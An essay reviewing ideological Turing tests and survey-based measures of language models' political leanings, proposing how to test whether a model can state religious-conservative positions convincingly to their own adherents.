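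He had left out the harsh things many liberals say about libertarians, such as that they are apologists for corporations. He does not write that way when arguing for his own views, and he thinks rough language puts off anyone who doesn't already agree. But readers take a willingness to attack opponents as a sign of real belief. He had also spent much of the post answering objections, as he does when writing as himself.

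Somin's choice of subject and speaker also counted against him. He wrote about absolute poverty instead of inequality, partly because he finds the liberal case on poverty stronger. He also wrote as a utilitarian liberal comfortable with mainstream economics, the kind of liberal most like himself.

An outsider writing as a traditionalist could easily do the same. Asked to defend the traditional family, a secular economist might write about falling birth rates and lonely old people because he finds those points persuasive. His case would be reasonable and polite, but it wouldn't mention sin or obedience. Many religious conservatives would agree with every sentence and still doubt that a fellow believer had written it.

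### When believers ask the questions

In all of these studies, the impostor decided what to say on the subject. Collins and Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, instead let believers ask questions, using a method called the Imitation Game. *Quantifying the Tacit* reports that they tried it on active Christians and secular students, among other groups. *Evaluating the Imitation Game as a method for comparative research* (Evans, Collins and colleagues, 2021) then describes twelve rounds of games about religion in seven European countries between 2011 and 2013.

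The researchers expected non-Christians to pass more easily where Christianity is part of everyday life, because people there would pick up its language from those around them. To make this testable, they first used existing surveys to classify the countries as religious or secular. Poland and Italy counted as religious. In the World Values Survey, 75 per cent of Poles and 54 per cent of Italians said they went to a service at least once a month. Finland, Hungary, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom counted as secular.

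Each round began with live games between students. An active Christian questioned another active Christian and a non-religious student who was pretending to be one. The questioners chose what to ask, so the questions reflected what local believers thought an outsider would not know. The researchers then sent the questions to between 165 and 241 non-Christian students in each round, who answered as if they were Christians. Two new Christian judges saw each pretender's answers beside those of a genuine Christian, decided which was which, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

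The researchers counted a verdict as right or wrong only if the judge's confidence was 3 or 4, and treated the rest as unsure. They then calculated:

pass rate = 1 − (right − wrong) ÷ (right + wrong + unsure)

Suppose that out of 100 verdicts, 50 are right, 20 are wrong and 30 are unsure. The pass rate is 1 − (50 − 20)/100, or 70 per cent, although judges were fooled only 20 times. A pass rate of 100 per cent means judges were confidently wrong as often as they were confidently right. Mastroianni's readers performed at chance, so his writers would have scored roughly 100 per cent.

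| City | First visit | Second visit |
|---|---|---|
| Palermo, Italy | 99% (2012) | none |
| Wrocław, Poland | 93% (2011) | none |
| Budapest, Hungary | 84% (2012) | 59% (2013) |
| Cardiff, UK | 74% (2011) | 61% (2012) |
| Helsinki, Finland | 65% (2012) | 64% (2013) |
| Trondheim, Norway | 57% (2012) | 38% (2013) |
| Rotterdam, Netherlands | 24% (2012) | 17% (2013) |

The prediction broadly held. Scores were above 90 per cent in both cities in religious countries and lower in the others. Evans and colleagues repeated the tests in the secular countries, in most cases about a year later, and got similar results in Cardiff, Helsinki and Rotterdam. They did not return to Palermo or Wrocław, where the scores were already near the maximum. Palermo's 99 per cent is less reliable than it looks, because the researchers used only six sets of questions there, compared with 10 to 23 elsewhere.

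The results in Budapest and Trondheim did not replicate. The first Budapest score was surprisingly high, so the researchers showed the same answers to Christian judges from Pécs, a Hungarian city they expected to be more traditional, and got a similar result. This suggests that the Budapest judges did not cause the high score. The pretenders may have known a lot about Christianity, or the researchers may have recruited an unusual group. After the lower score in 2013, the researchers settled on the second explanation. They could not run a third test in Trondheim, so they gave more weight to the score that fitted their expectations. That is a weak reason when the test is meant to check those expectations. The researchers acknowledge that they relied on judgement here and argue that no statistical test could have removed the need for it.

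Rotterdam is the most interesting case for traditionalist positions. The researchers had not expected its low score, which fell further when they repeated the games. With help from a Dutch colleague, they concluded that many of the Christian students probably came from the Dutch Bible Belt, a region where orthodox Protestants have their own schools, newspaper and political party. Dutch people outside that community seldom hear its members talk. By contrast, a nonbelieving student in Palermo has probably been to baptisms and first communions, and may have a grandmother who prays the rosary.

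This explanation came after the results, and nobody has tested it by comparing Bible Belt students with other Dutch Christians. But it fits the theory behind the method, and it suggests that outsiders do worst at imitating religious communities that keep to themselves. It is harder to reconcile with the finding by Brand and colleagues that discussion with opponents made no difference, though growing up among believers may teach people things that arguing with them does not.

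The study also has practical weaknesses. All the players were students. On local advice, the researchers recruited "secular" students in some places and "non-Christian" ones in others, and they kept changing their software and procedures during the study. Differences of a few points between cities are therefore weak evidence, but the gap between Palermo and Rotterdam is too wide to dismiss for these reasons.

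#### The blogger's version

Leah Libresco, an atheist blogger who later became a Catholic, started running her own tests on religion in 2011. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, fifteen contestants, some atheist and some Christian, answered four questions as atheists and four as Christians, and readers voted on who was genuine. Caplan, who voted, wrote on Econlib (2011) that the answers were amazingly credible and that he was no more than 80 per cent sure about any of them. He took a mention of obscure atheist authors as a sign of a real atheist, and a long discussion of the problem of evil as a sign of a Christian, since he had rarely heard atheists make much of it.

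Signs like these can mislead. In *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument*, Libresco recalls a Catholic who won as a fake atheist because he mentioned liking the webcomic SMBC, and atheist judges assumed no Christian would. Christians did better than atheists overall that year, which she attributes to her questions, because they made atheists' answers easy to guess. When she asked stranger questions the next year, the answers varied much more, and some atheists accused one another of being fakes.

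From then on, the test partly measured how much atheists agree with each other. A liberal Christian who answered honestly also did badly, because the judges associated liberal views with atheism. One of Libresco's readers argued that honest Christians who know they will be judged may write what a typical Christian would say. The atheists then only have to imitate a stereotype, which is easier. Libresco replied that she had told contestants to be honest when they answered as themselves, but the reader pointed out that an honest person still has to decide what to emphasise.

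Libresco counted only the votes of people who said they belonged to the group in question. In *Returning to Turing Test Methodology* (Patheos, 2012), she reports that the number of judges fell steeply from one entry to the next as people got tired of reading. Her contestants and judges were self-selected, so her tests cannot show how well atheists or Christians in general would do, but they are better evidence of how judges go wrong.

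### Predicting answers to a questionnaire

Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, asked 2,212 Americans to fill in a questionnaire about five kinds of moral concern: harm, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. People answered some parts as themselves and others as they thought a typical liberal or conservative would. The researchers could then compare these guesses with liberals' and conservatives' own answers.

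People correctly believed that liberals give more weight to harm and fairness, and conservatives to loyalty, authority and purity, but they greatly exaggerated the differences. On a six-point scale, the average gap between real liberals and real conservatives was 0.57 points, while people imagined a gap of 1.41. Even people at the two extremes differed by only 0.98 points.

Liberals were the least accurate. They underestimated how much conservatives care about harm and fairness by almost a full standard deviation on average, which is a large error. Moderates were off by about half a standard deviation, and conservatives, who were describing their own side, by about a third. Liberals also overestimated how much other liberals care about harm and fairness, and underestimated how much they care about loyalty, authority and purity. Conservatives were the most accurate about harm and fairness,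 and moderates about the other three.

This is the reverse of Krugman's claim that liberals understand conservatives better than conservatives understand liberals, but it does not decisively refute him. The participants were visitors to a research website, and Graham and colleagues warn that the conservatives among them may have known more liberals than most conservatives do. Neither Mastroianni nor Brand and colleagues found that one side was clearly better at writing as the other.

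Liberals can misjudge conservatives badly on a questionnaire and still pass as Republicans in writing. Part of the reason may be that, as Mastroianni suspects, researchers who study misperception pick questions likely to reveal it. He also thinks some participants use such surveys to express dislike. A Democrat who ticks the box saying that conservatives don't care about suffering may be insulting them, but he will hide his dislike if he can win a bonus by sounding like a Republican.

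The tasks also require different knowledge. Predicting a questionnaire answer requires knowing how much the average member of a group cares about something, while a convincing statement needs a reason that some member might give, and the writer can leave out whatever he doesn't know. A liberal who believes that conservatives are indifferent to the poor will score badly on a question about compassion, but when posing as a Republican he can write about taxes and the border without revealing that mistake. Someone else could use opinion polls to predict every average correctly and still be unable to explain why anyone cares about purity.

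Genuine members can also fail the questionnaire task. Conservatives misjudged the typical conservative, but that doesn't mean they don't hold conservative views. Liberals and conservatives share much the same exaggerated picture of a typical conservative, so an impostor who writes from that picture may look more authentic to conservative judges than an honest but unusual conservative. Libresco's liberal Christian found something similar in her own case.

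### How much a short statement can reveal

A short written test can expose someone who doesn't know the usual reasons for a view, or who can't state them without contempt, but it is poor at showing whether a writer knows anything more. One of Mastroianni's readers objected that anyone can write the words "I am a Republican", and that a paragraph is not so different. A judge has to be able to ask the writer why they hold the view to find out what else the writer knows about it.

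Experimental History gives reasons to doubt that this would help. Fakers might be less convincing over 1,000 words or under questioning, but genuine partisans might also struggle to write that much convincingly about their beliefs, everyone may start to look suspicious when questioned, and judges may not know what to ask. The Cardiff games partly address these doubts. In Rotterdam, Christian students with no special training found questions that outsiders could not answer. In Palermo and Wrocław, outsiders answered most of what believers asked them, presumably because they had the knowledge. The groups, subjects and scoring all differ from those in Mastroianni's study, so the comparison is loose, but it gives some reason to think that questions from adherents can distinguish people who know a way of life from people who only know its slogans.

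Readers can also judge whether a statement is genuine by its style. Another of Mastroianni's readers recognised a genuine statement because it was long and rambling and contained a very specific local story. A well-informed faker could therefore seem less genuine just by writing more neatly. This is a particular risk for a language model, which tends to write in an orderly way unless told not to.

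If a model wrote a hundred words as a Republican and readers could not tell them from a real Republican's, it would have done as well as an ordinary Mechanical Turk worker motivated by a bonus. It would have to do much better to impress an orthodox Protestant from the Dutch Bible Belt. Postliberalism may be harder even at a hundred words, because most people have some idea why their neighbours vote Republican, but few could finish the sentence "I'm a postliberal because".

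## How to design a test with adherents as judges

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have shown religious conservatives or postliberals an unlabeled mix of statements from a language model and from their own side, and asked them to pick out the genuine ones. Several studies do part of this.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closest to an ideological Turing test with adherents as judges. They asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 disputed issues, including abortion, and sorted the raters by their own position on each issue. Some answers argued for only one side, so the data show how opponents of legal abortion rated a model's case against it. But the raters knew that every answer came from an AI, and they had no statement by a human opponent of abortion for comparison. Their approval shows that they liked an answer,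 not that they would have thought someone on their own side wrote it.

The tests on religion leave out more. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (2026) uses a model to grade how encouraging or discouraging an answer is, and checks the model's grades against those of six people from the research group. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) uses a model to check only whether an answer mentions religion.

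The best template is *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021), in which eight blind and eight sighted people all answered the same question, how they would cross a street, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. A separate group of 221 people then read the 32 descriptions one at a time and decided whether each was genuine. These judges were blind people, sighted people who seldom met anyone blind, and sighted specialists who teach blind people to get around. A test of traditionalist positions could keep this structure and add a language model to the pretenders.

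### Choosing positions and questions

Each test should cover one position, narrow enough that its holders mostly agree on it. A test for integralists could use "The state should recognise the Catholic Church and support its mission", but "traditional values" would be too broad for any group. Researchers who want to cover several positions can run a separate test for each, with its own adherents and statements.

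A model can answer a familiar question by reciting what others have written, and some questions are more familiar than they look. Germany has had a church tax for generations, for example, and people have written a great deal about whether the state should collect money for churches. A better question applies the position to a case that few people have considered and that a catechism wouldn't answer, such as this invented one: "A government offers parents a tax cut for every evening of the week on which they switch off the internet at home. Is this a good law?" An integralist might welcome a law that teaches families good habits. An evangelical who likes the habit might still object to officials checking what happens in his living room.

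Adherents should write the questions, since Christian students in Rotterdam found ones that outsiders couldn't answer. The researchers then search for published answers, drop any question with a close match, and keep the rest offline until the model has answered them. They should also pilot the questions. If adherents can't tell one another's answers from outsiders' answers, the answers to that question are too easy to fake. Only humans should write answers for the pilot, because otherwise the researchers might choose the questions the model happens to fail.

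Two or three familiar questions are also worth keeping. A model that does well on those but badly on the new ones has probably learned what traditionalists write without learning how they would answer a new question.

### Collecting the statements

Suppose each judge reads 14 statements, in random order:

| Kind of statement | Who writes it | Number per judge | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Adherents | 4 | Shows how often judges accept their own side |
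| Rewritten genuine | Adherents, with the wording redone by a model | 2 | Shows whether judges react to machine style |
| Outsider | People who don't hold the view | 3 | Gives the human comparison |
| Model | The model under test | 3 | Gives the result of interest |
| Caricature | Writers told to get the view wrong | 2 | Shows whether judges can detect failure |

Adherents and outsiders should get the same question, time and basic pay, and outsiders should also earn a bonus for each adherent they convince. A reader of Experimental History suggested a different bonus, which pays writers for each adherent they convince and fines them for each outsider. Writers could then earn money only by using signs that adherents know and outsiders miss. This would be a good side experiment for finding out whether such signs exist, but in the main test it would encourage people to write in code.

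Genuine statements have become harder to collect. Experimental History points out that its writers took part before ChatGPT, when it was not so easy to produce human-sounding text on demand. Someone paid to explain his faith online today may paste in a chatbot's answer, and the researchers would then be comparing model output with model output. Arsal and colleagues recorded people speaking, which makes cheating difficult, and transcribed the recordings with small changes for clarity. Having participants write for an hour under supervision, in a church hall for example, would also work.

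The model's instructions can determine the result. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had judges chat with a person and a machine at the same time and try to pick the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to act as an introverted young person who knew internet slang, judges picked it over the real human 73 per cent of the time. Without that persona, they picked it 36 per cent of the time. An ideological Turing test should therefore report at least two results, one for a single-line request and one for a detailed brief. The researchers should settle the wording of both on practice questions, show the same brief to the human outsiders, and use the model's first answer every time. If they generate twenty answers and submit the best one, the result will partly reflect their own ability to recognise a good statement of the position.

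The caricatures serve the same purpose as ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that Jones and Bergen included in their study. Judges chose ELIZA over the human only 23 per cent of the time, so they were paying attention and could recognise a poor imitation. Crude caricatures ("I want the internet off because my pastor told me to") can show only this about the judges. Some should be subtler and use the right vocabulary but give reasons an adherent wouldn't, such as an integralist who wants the law because the state ought to stay neutral between ways of life.

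Length can also reveal which responses are imitations. In the blindness study, descriptions by blind people averaged 338 words and imitations by sighted people averaged 184, so a judge could have done quite well by picking the longer ones. A belief test could ask everyone for 120 to 150 words in the first person, and an editor who doesn't know the sources could correct the spelling. Unlike Brand and colleagues, the editor should leave any sneering in, because the judges will rate sympathy.

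### Asking for four ratings

The researchers can truthfully tell the judges that some of the writers hold the view and some don't, without mentioning machines. A judge first rates each statement's genuineness by deciding whether the writer holds the view, saying how sure she is, and giving her reason. She then gives separate ratings for accuracy, sympathy and endorsement.

These four questions may all measure the same thing. Stray and colleagues asked separately about approval, bias, fairness, how well an answer summed up the issue, and whether it included the rater's own view, along with two questions about trusting and using the model. The answers all correlated strongly. The researchers note that studies of news credibility have found the same pattern, with accuracy, fairness and honesty all reducing to a single factor. People seem to form one overall impression of a text and base their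 answer to each question on it.

Having a different group of judges give each rating would at least keep one answer from influencing the next. Asking judges to underline every sentence they would deny also makes accuracy more concrete. To check whether the ratings measure different things, researchers can include one statement that is accurate but sneering and another that is warm but wrong about adherents' reasons. If judges give both the same accuracy score, the accuracy scale has failed, and the researchers should report a single score for approval.

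### Deciding who may judge

Mastroianni found that party members were no better than their opponents at spotting impostors in their own party, but Arsal and colleagues' results suggest that adherents can still be worth recruiting. The estimates in their statistical model give a d-prime for spotting sighted people who pretended to be blind of about 0.94 for blind judges, 0.68 for the specialists and 0.44 for other sighted people. Blind people know things about crossing a road that most sighted people have never needed to learn, and adherents should have a similar advantage wherever outsiders seldom hear a position from people who hold it. Including some outsiders among the judges would show whether adherents have this advantage.

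The specialists' score bears on whether the judges should be scholars or ordinary believers. A professor who studies evangelicals without being one resembles the sighted specialist, and might do nearly as well as a member. A theologian who belongs to the tradition could catch errors that a parishioner would miss, such as confusing integralism with rule by priests. But he might also reject a parishioner's genuine statement because it muddles doctrine. A model trained on more encyclicals than parish newsletters might satisfy the theologians but sound odd to the parishioners. It seems best to have ordinary believers judge whether a statement is genuine, have both groups judge its accuracy, and publish each group's accuracy scores separately.

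The researchers then need a rule for who counts as an adherent. Stray and colleagues sorted people by their answer to one policy question for each issue, such as whether abortion should be legal. That suits a study of approval, but an atheist who opposes abortion is not qualified to judge a religious argument against it. Self-description works better for evangelicals, although some people may use the label mainly to signal their politics. It works badly for integralists and postliberals, because many who hold these views have probably never used the words. Researchers could find these people by requiring judges to accept a list of claims, but then whoever writes the list decides what the position is.

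Researchers could use both tests as a workable compromise where the label is common. An evangelical judge, for example, would call herself evangelical and also accept the claim being tested. Where the label is rare, they could rely on a short list of claims and ask known adherents to correct it before recruiting judges. They should also record how often judges attend services and what they read, to see whether the results depend on either.

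#### Reporting a split

A model asked to defend the internet tax cut as a "religious conservative" might argue that the law should train families in virtue. If 70 per cent of the integralist judges called the statement genuine but only 20 per cent of the evangelicals did, the average across equal-sized groups would be 45 per cent. Two lukewarm groups could produce the same average, so it would hide the useful finding that the model wrote a Catholic argument when asked for a generally religious one.

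Each group needs its own result, reported alongside the rate at which that group accepted genuine statements from its own members, and any claim that a model passed should name the group. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (2025), which tested models on religious questions, provides a precedent by drawing its sample for human checking separately from each school of Islamic law. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of work on making models represent many viewpoints, likewise suggests comparing a model with a separate set of human views for each group instead of one set that everyone is supposed to accept.

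The same survey describes two measures that would catch a different kind of failure. A model could write twenty convincing evangelical statements that all rest on the same reason. Judges who saw three of them might notice nothing wrong, although twenty real evangelicals would have disagreed with one another. The measures compare the whole set of views the model produces with the whole set that adherents hold:

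coverage = views that appear in both sets ÷ views adherents hold

validity = views that appear in both sets ÷ views the model produces

If adherents give five distinct reasons for or against the tax cut, and the model gives four over many attempts, the model might match three of theirs. Its coverage would then be 60 per cent (three of the five) and its validity 75 per cent (three of the four). The model with one reason for everything would have a validity of 100 per cent and a coverage of 20 per cent.

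### Working out the score

The main score compares how often judges accept genuine statements with how often they accept the model's:

d′ = z(genuine statements called genuine) − z(model statements called genuine)

Here *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Suppose judges label 62 per cent of genuine statements and 55 per cent of the model's statements "genuine". The *z* values are 0.31 and 0.13, and their difference, d-prime, is about 0.18. Both percentages are above 50 because these judges lean towards answering "genuine", and subtracting one *z* value from the other corrects for that.

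A d-prime of 0.18 is small. A judge with no lean either way would be right about 54 per cent of the time. It is tempting to conclude that the model has passed, but the same 0.18 could come from three very different studies:

| | Outsiders' statements called genuine | d-prime | Caricatures called genuine | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study A | 57% | 0.13 | 54% | 0.21 |
| Study B | 54% | 0.21 | 12% | 1.48 |
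| Study C | 38% | 0.61 | 12% | 1.48 |

In Study A, the judges accepted caricatures about as readily as other answers. They may have been bored, or the question may have been impossible to get wrong. Either way, the model's score is not evidence of skill. In Study B, the judges could recognise nonsense, but ordinary outsiders did as well as the model, so passing required only common knowledge. Study C's result is the most impressive because the model convinced adherents and most human outsiders did not.

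Even in Study C, failing to find a difference would not prove that the model's statements were equal to genuine ones. If the 62 and 55 per cent came from 200 verdicts on each kind of statement, the 95 per cent confidence interval for d-prime would run from about −0.07 to 0.43. The interval includes zero, so many researchers would report "no significant difference", but its upper end is about how well the sighted judges did at spotting people who only pretended to be blind. If a pass means no significant difference, a model is most likely to pass when the study is very small.

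Researchers can avoid this by deciding beforehand how small a difference counts as none. They might choose a d-prime between −0.2 and 0.2, and claim equality only if the whole confidence interval falls within those limits. If the model's statements really were as convincing as genuine ones, they would need roughly 850 verdicts on each kind of statement to have an 80 per cent chance of showing it. With 14 statements per judge, as above, 300 judges would supply 900 verdicts on the model's statements and 1,200 on genuine ones. The test would need 300 integralists and another 300 evangelicals, and that many integralists may be hard to find. If the true difference were 0.18, the interval would need about 30,000 verdicts on each kind of statement to fit within the limits, because 0.18 is so close to 0.2.

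These figures are also optimistic because they assume that every verdict is independent. But a trusting judge accepts nearly everything, and one unusually convincing statement can fool thirty people. Arsal and colleagues used a statistical model that allowed for differences between judges, descriptions and speakers, and a test of beliefs should do the same. It should also use many statements from each source, because even nine hundred verdicts on three statements would be very weak evidence of how the model performs in general.

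A score can also fall below zero. If judges accepted 70 per cent of the model's statements and 62 per cent of genuine ones, d-prime would be −0.22. The model would have fooled the judges, but they would still be telling the two kinds of statement apart and preferring the model's, perhaps because it writes what a typical believer is supposed to say.

### When judges detect a machine

A judge may reject a model's statement because it sounds like a chatbot wrote it, even if all of its content fits the position. The test would then measure whether judges can detect a machine, and the researchers would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't know the view.

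*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, PLOS One, 2026) gives the best evidence of how this can happen. The researchers gave 60 dilemmas, some moral and some trivial, to 30 people and two models from the GPT-3.5 family, and collected a yes-or-no answer and a written reason for each. Another 230 people then read about 45 answers each. They guessed whether a human or an AI had written each answer, with a five-cent bonus for each correct guess, and said whether they agreed with it.

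The guesses were right 64 per cent of the time for the older model and 71 per cent for the newer one. The features that gave the models away often had little to do with morals. Their answers were longer, had fewer typing errors, used "I" less and tended to repeat the word "appropriate" from the question. When the researchers had a model shorten the older model's answers and add a few typing errors, detection fell. In dilemmas about harming someone directly, such as pushing a man off a bridge to save five others, it fell below 60 per cent, which was still better than chance. Matching length and spelling therefore solves only part of the problem.

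Some of the remaining cues would cause particular trouble here. Readers took words of formal reasoning, such as "additionally" and "reason", as signs of a machine. By that standard, a human Thomist who argues from premises to a conclusion would look like a chatbot, while an evangelical who tells his conversion story would look human. Readers also associated talk of costs and benefits with AI, although these models were no more inclined than people to sacrifice one person for several. In a test of traditionalist positions, a judge may reject a statement that weighs consequences because it sounds like a machine or because it sounds like a secular economist, and the experimenter can't tell which from her "no".

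People also agreed less with answers they thought an AI had written, whoever had actually written them. Yet in the dilemmas about direct harm, they agreed more with the answers the AI had actually written. Garcia and colleagues call the first pattern an anti-AI bias, but the causation could partly run the other way. The same person rated their agreement with a text and guessed its source, so someone who disliked an answer may have decided that a machine wrote it. Assigning "human" and "AI" labels at random would help to settle this. Either way, a judge's endorsement rating is hard to interpret once they suspect that a machine wrote the answer.

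The percentages are out of date because the researchers collected their data between February and May 2024, using models that were already old. They also did not preregister the study. They call the results a snapshot and say that detection needs testing again with newer systems. None of the readers judged a statement of their own creed.

It would help to say nothing to the judges about machines until they have given their ratings. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) describes a study in which participants first compared pairs of moral passages, supposing that people had written all of them, on questions such as which writer seemed more virtuous. They then learned that a computer had written some of the passages and tried to guess which. The paper also points out that a machine can fail a Turing test because its answers seem better than a human's.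 In a test of beliefs, the judges would give all four ratings first and then say whether they thought a person or a program wrote each statement. They would need a full explanation at the end and the right to withdraw their answers.

The other precaution is to include statements that adherents wrote and a model then rephrased without changing the claims. The original writers have to check the rephrased versions before the judges see them, because the model may change the meaning along with the wording, for example by replacing "sin" with "harm". Suppose judges accept 62 per cent of the untouched statements, 50 per cent of the rephrased ones and 48 per cent of the model's own. Rephrasing accounts for 12 of the 14 points between the adherents' statements and the model's, so most of the gap is due to style. If judges had accepted 61 per cent of the rephrased statements, most of the gap would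 be due to what the model said.

### Single statements or live questioning

Live questions, as in Caplan's version, would let judges probe a written answer, but Arsal and colleagues left them out for two reasons that also apply here. Some judges ask harder questions than others, so two pretenders may not face the same test. A judge who compares two answers side by side may also choose the impostor merely because the genuine speaker answered poorly that day. When a model takes part, live conversation also encourages judges to look for the machine. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that most of Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk about daily activities, opinions and feelings. Adherents who knew that a machine was present might do the same and hardly discuss the common good.

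More time doesn't necessarily help judges. Dolan reports that in a second study, with conversations of fifteen minutes instead of five, judges took GPT-5 for the human 59 per cent of the time and ELIZA 17 per cent. Shared experience may help, however. In the five-minute games, students at one university did slightly better than strangers recruited online, and UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* suggests that they could question one another about things like local campus details. Members of a church have much more in common than a campus, so models might do considerably worse against their questions than they did in these studies, though nobody has tested this.

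A relay would keep some of the benefit. Each writer answers the standard question, an adherent reads the answer and writes one follow-up, and the writer replies within a day, so that typing speed doesn't reveal which writer is the model. For example, an integralist who had just read a fluent defence of the internet tax cut might ask, "Would you still want this law if the government that enforced it hated the Church?" Some new judges then rate the first answer alone, and others rate the whole exchange. If the acceptance rate for adherents stayed at 62 per cent with the follow-up included, while the model's dropped from 55 to 35, the model's first answers would have passed only because nobody had asked about them.

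## What political-leaning questionnaires measure and miss

Outside researchers who call a language model left-wing or right-wing have usually given it a questionnaire. They make it choose from set answers to a fixed list of questions, then convert its choices into a position on a political scale. A questionnaire is much cheaper than recruiting several hundred integralists to read statements. It shows which positions a model picks from a list, but not whether the model could state any of them in a way their holders would accept.

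### How answers become a position

The Political Compass is a popular online test with 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Five propositions are about religion, six are about sex, and most of the rest are about economics and society (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*). Respondents choose from four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. A weighted sum of the answers gives each respondent a position on two scales, left to right on economics and libertarian to authoritarian on social questions.

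OpinionQA compares a model with real groups of people. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built it from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in polls by Pew Research, an American polling organisation, along with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For each question they recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer, which yields a spread of opinion instead of a single choice. They then measured how close the model's spread was to a group's:

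closeness = the average, over all questions, of 1 − (distance between the two spreads ÷ largest possible distance)

In symbols:

A(D₁, D₂; Q) = (1/|Q|) × Σ [1 − W(D₁(q), D₂(q)) / (N − 1)], summed over every question q in Q

D₁(q) and D₂(q) are the two distributions of answers to question q, |Q| is the number of questions, and N is the number of answer options. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the least movement along the answer scale needed to turn one distribution into the other. The score is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if all the answers in one are at the opposite end of the scale from all the answers in the other.

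Suppose a question asks how important religion is, with four answers from "very" to "not at all". Churchgoers split 70, 20, 10 and 0 per cent, and the model splits 10, 20, 30 and 40. The running totals after each of the first three answers are 70, 90 and 100 per cent for churchgoers and 10, 30 and 60 for the model. The gaps of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 add up to a W of 1.6, so closeness is 1 − 1.6/3, or about 0.47.

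Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models, all now obsolete. On most topics, the models' answers differed from the American public's about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers differ on climate change. Every model poorly matched the views of some groups, including people who often attend religious services. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group improved the match only modestly. One OpenAI model assigned more than 99 per cent probability to approving of Joe Biden, a more uniform response than Democrats gave.

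### What recent tests have found

The current version of *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers 43 models. The researchers told each model to pretend to be a member of Congress voting on 1,221 bills, a Supreme Court justice deciding 1,749 cases, and a voter answering 46 survey questions. They then placed the models on the same scales as real legislators, justices and 60,000 voters.

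The results depend on which group the models are compared with. Among legislators, the models spread across nearly the whole gap between the two parties. Among justices, every model was to the left of the moderate conservatives John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy, though most agreed about equally often with Republican and Democratic appointees. Among voters, every model was on the Democratic side, and the most liberal were well to the left of the average strong Democrat.

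Aldahoul and colleagues argue that a mild average can hide strong positions that cancel out. Mistral Large, for example, gave liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. The voter survey supports this argument only in part, because the models took very few strongly conservative positions that could cancel the strongly liberal ones. Across all models and issues, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3 per cent were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

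Their consistency measure gives a similar result. It codes each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then takes the variance, which is 1 for an even split and 0 for someone who always takes the same side. The median voter scored 0.79, roughly equivalent to a 73–27 split. The models averaged 0.60, about the same as strong partisans and equivalent to an 82–18 split. They looked much less consistent on court cases, where the researchers note that the text rarely makes clear which side is conservative. A model that can't tell may vote almost at random, which would make it look moderate.

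The survey positions may also exaggerate how partisan a model sounds in ordinary use. The researchers gave five newer models political questions that real users had asked ChatGPT. Three other models classed between 64 and 80 per cent of each model's answers as neutral and most of the rest as liberal. The three agreed with one another only modestly, so these percentages are rough.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports tests of seven chatbots, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the Political Compass and a 16-question Pew quiz that sorts Americans into political types. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, had moved noticeably right on the Compass since earlier testing, but the Pew quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's social network, cited mostly conservative outlets but still landed on the left in both tests.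 Arya, from the conservative network Gab, was the furthest right on both, but it changed its answers between attempts on 42.5 per cent of the questions and sometimes garbled the options, writing, for example, "agreeStrongly".

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) replaces the list of questions with 20 role-played disputes. In one, the model's daughter captains a sports team and thinks a rule about gender is unfair, but is afraid to say so. Over four stages, the model reacts, weighs its loyalties, names what it won't give up, and explains what it sacrificed. Three judge models then score its responses from 0 to 20 on each of ten values. Across eight models, egalitarianism averaged about 17 and collective responsibility about 16, but tradition averaged 7 and deference to authority 6. Models also committed more firmly in the role-play than when asked directly (4.5 versus 3.1 out of 5).

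The overall scores are harder to interpret. On a scale from −100 (right) to 100 (left), seven models averaged between 25 and 39, while Grok's scores varied too much to distinguish its average from zero. But when Khetan and Khetan gave the judges a deliberately balanced answer, it scored 15.5. The scale appears to treat moral certainty as conservative and nuanced pragmatism as liberal, so an answer that carefully covers both sides may score as left-wing just because of its manner. Measured from 15.5 instead of zero, the lowest-scoring of the seven leans left by only about 9 points.

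### When the wording changes the answer

Röttger and colleagues made the classic objection to these tests in 2024. Of the twelve studies they found that gave language models the Political Compass, ten forced the model to choose an answer. Without that pressure, none of the ten models they tested gave a usable answer every time, and several never did. In some of their own prompts, they told the model that the user would lose his job, or that his grandmother would die, unless it chose.

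Small changes in wording also changed the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". Its answers conflicted in this way on 23 of the 62 propositions. When the researchers asked for a short essay that took a clear stance, GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model reversed their usual answer on about a third of the propositions, always from agreement to disagreement. Either a tendency to agree with survey statements or a tendency to disagree in essays would produce that pattern.

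Later work confirms that wording and format matter, but disagrees about how much:

- *Measuring the Machine* (2026) found that answers to World Values Survey questions sometimes changed with the capitalisation of "God".
- *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) reworded a prompt and reversed its five-point scale, which moved ratings of political tweets by about one point on average.
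- *QSTN* (2025) compared eight ways of collecting survey answers from ten models and found significant differences between them. Restricting the model to set answers worked best for predicting how people had answered a closed survey.
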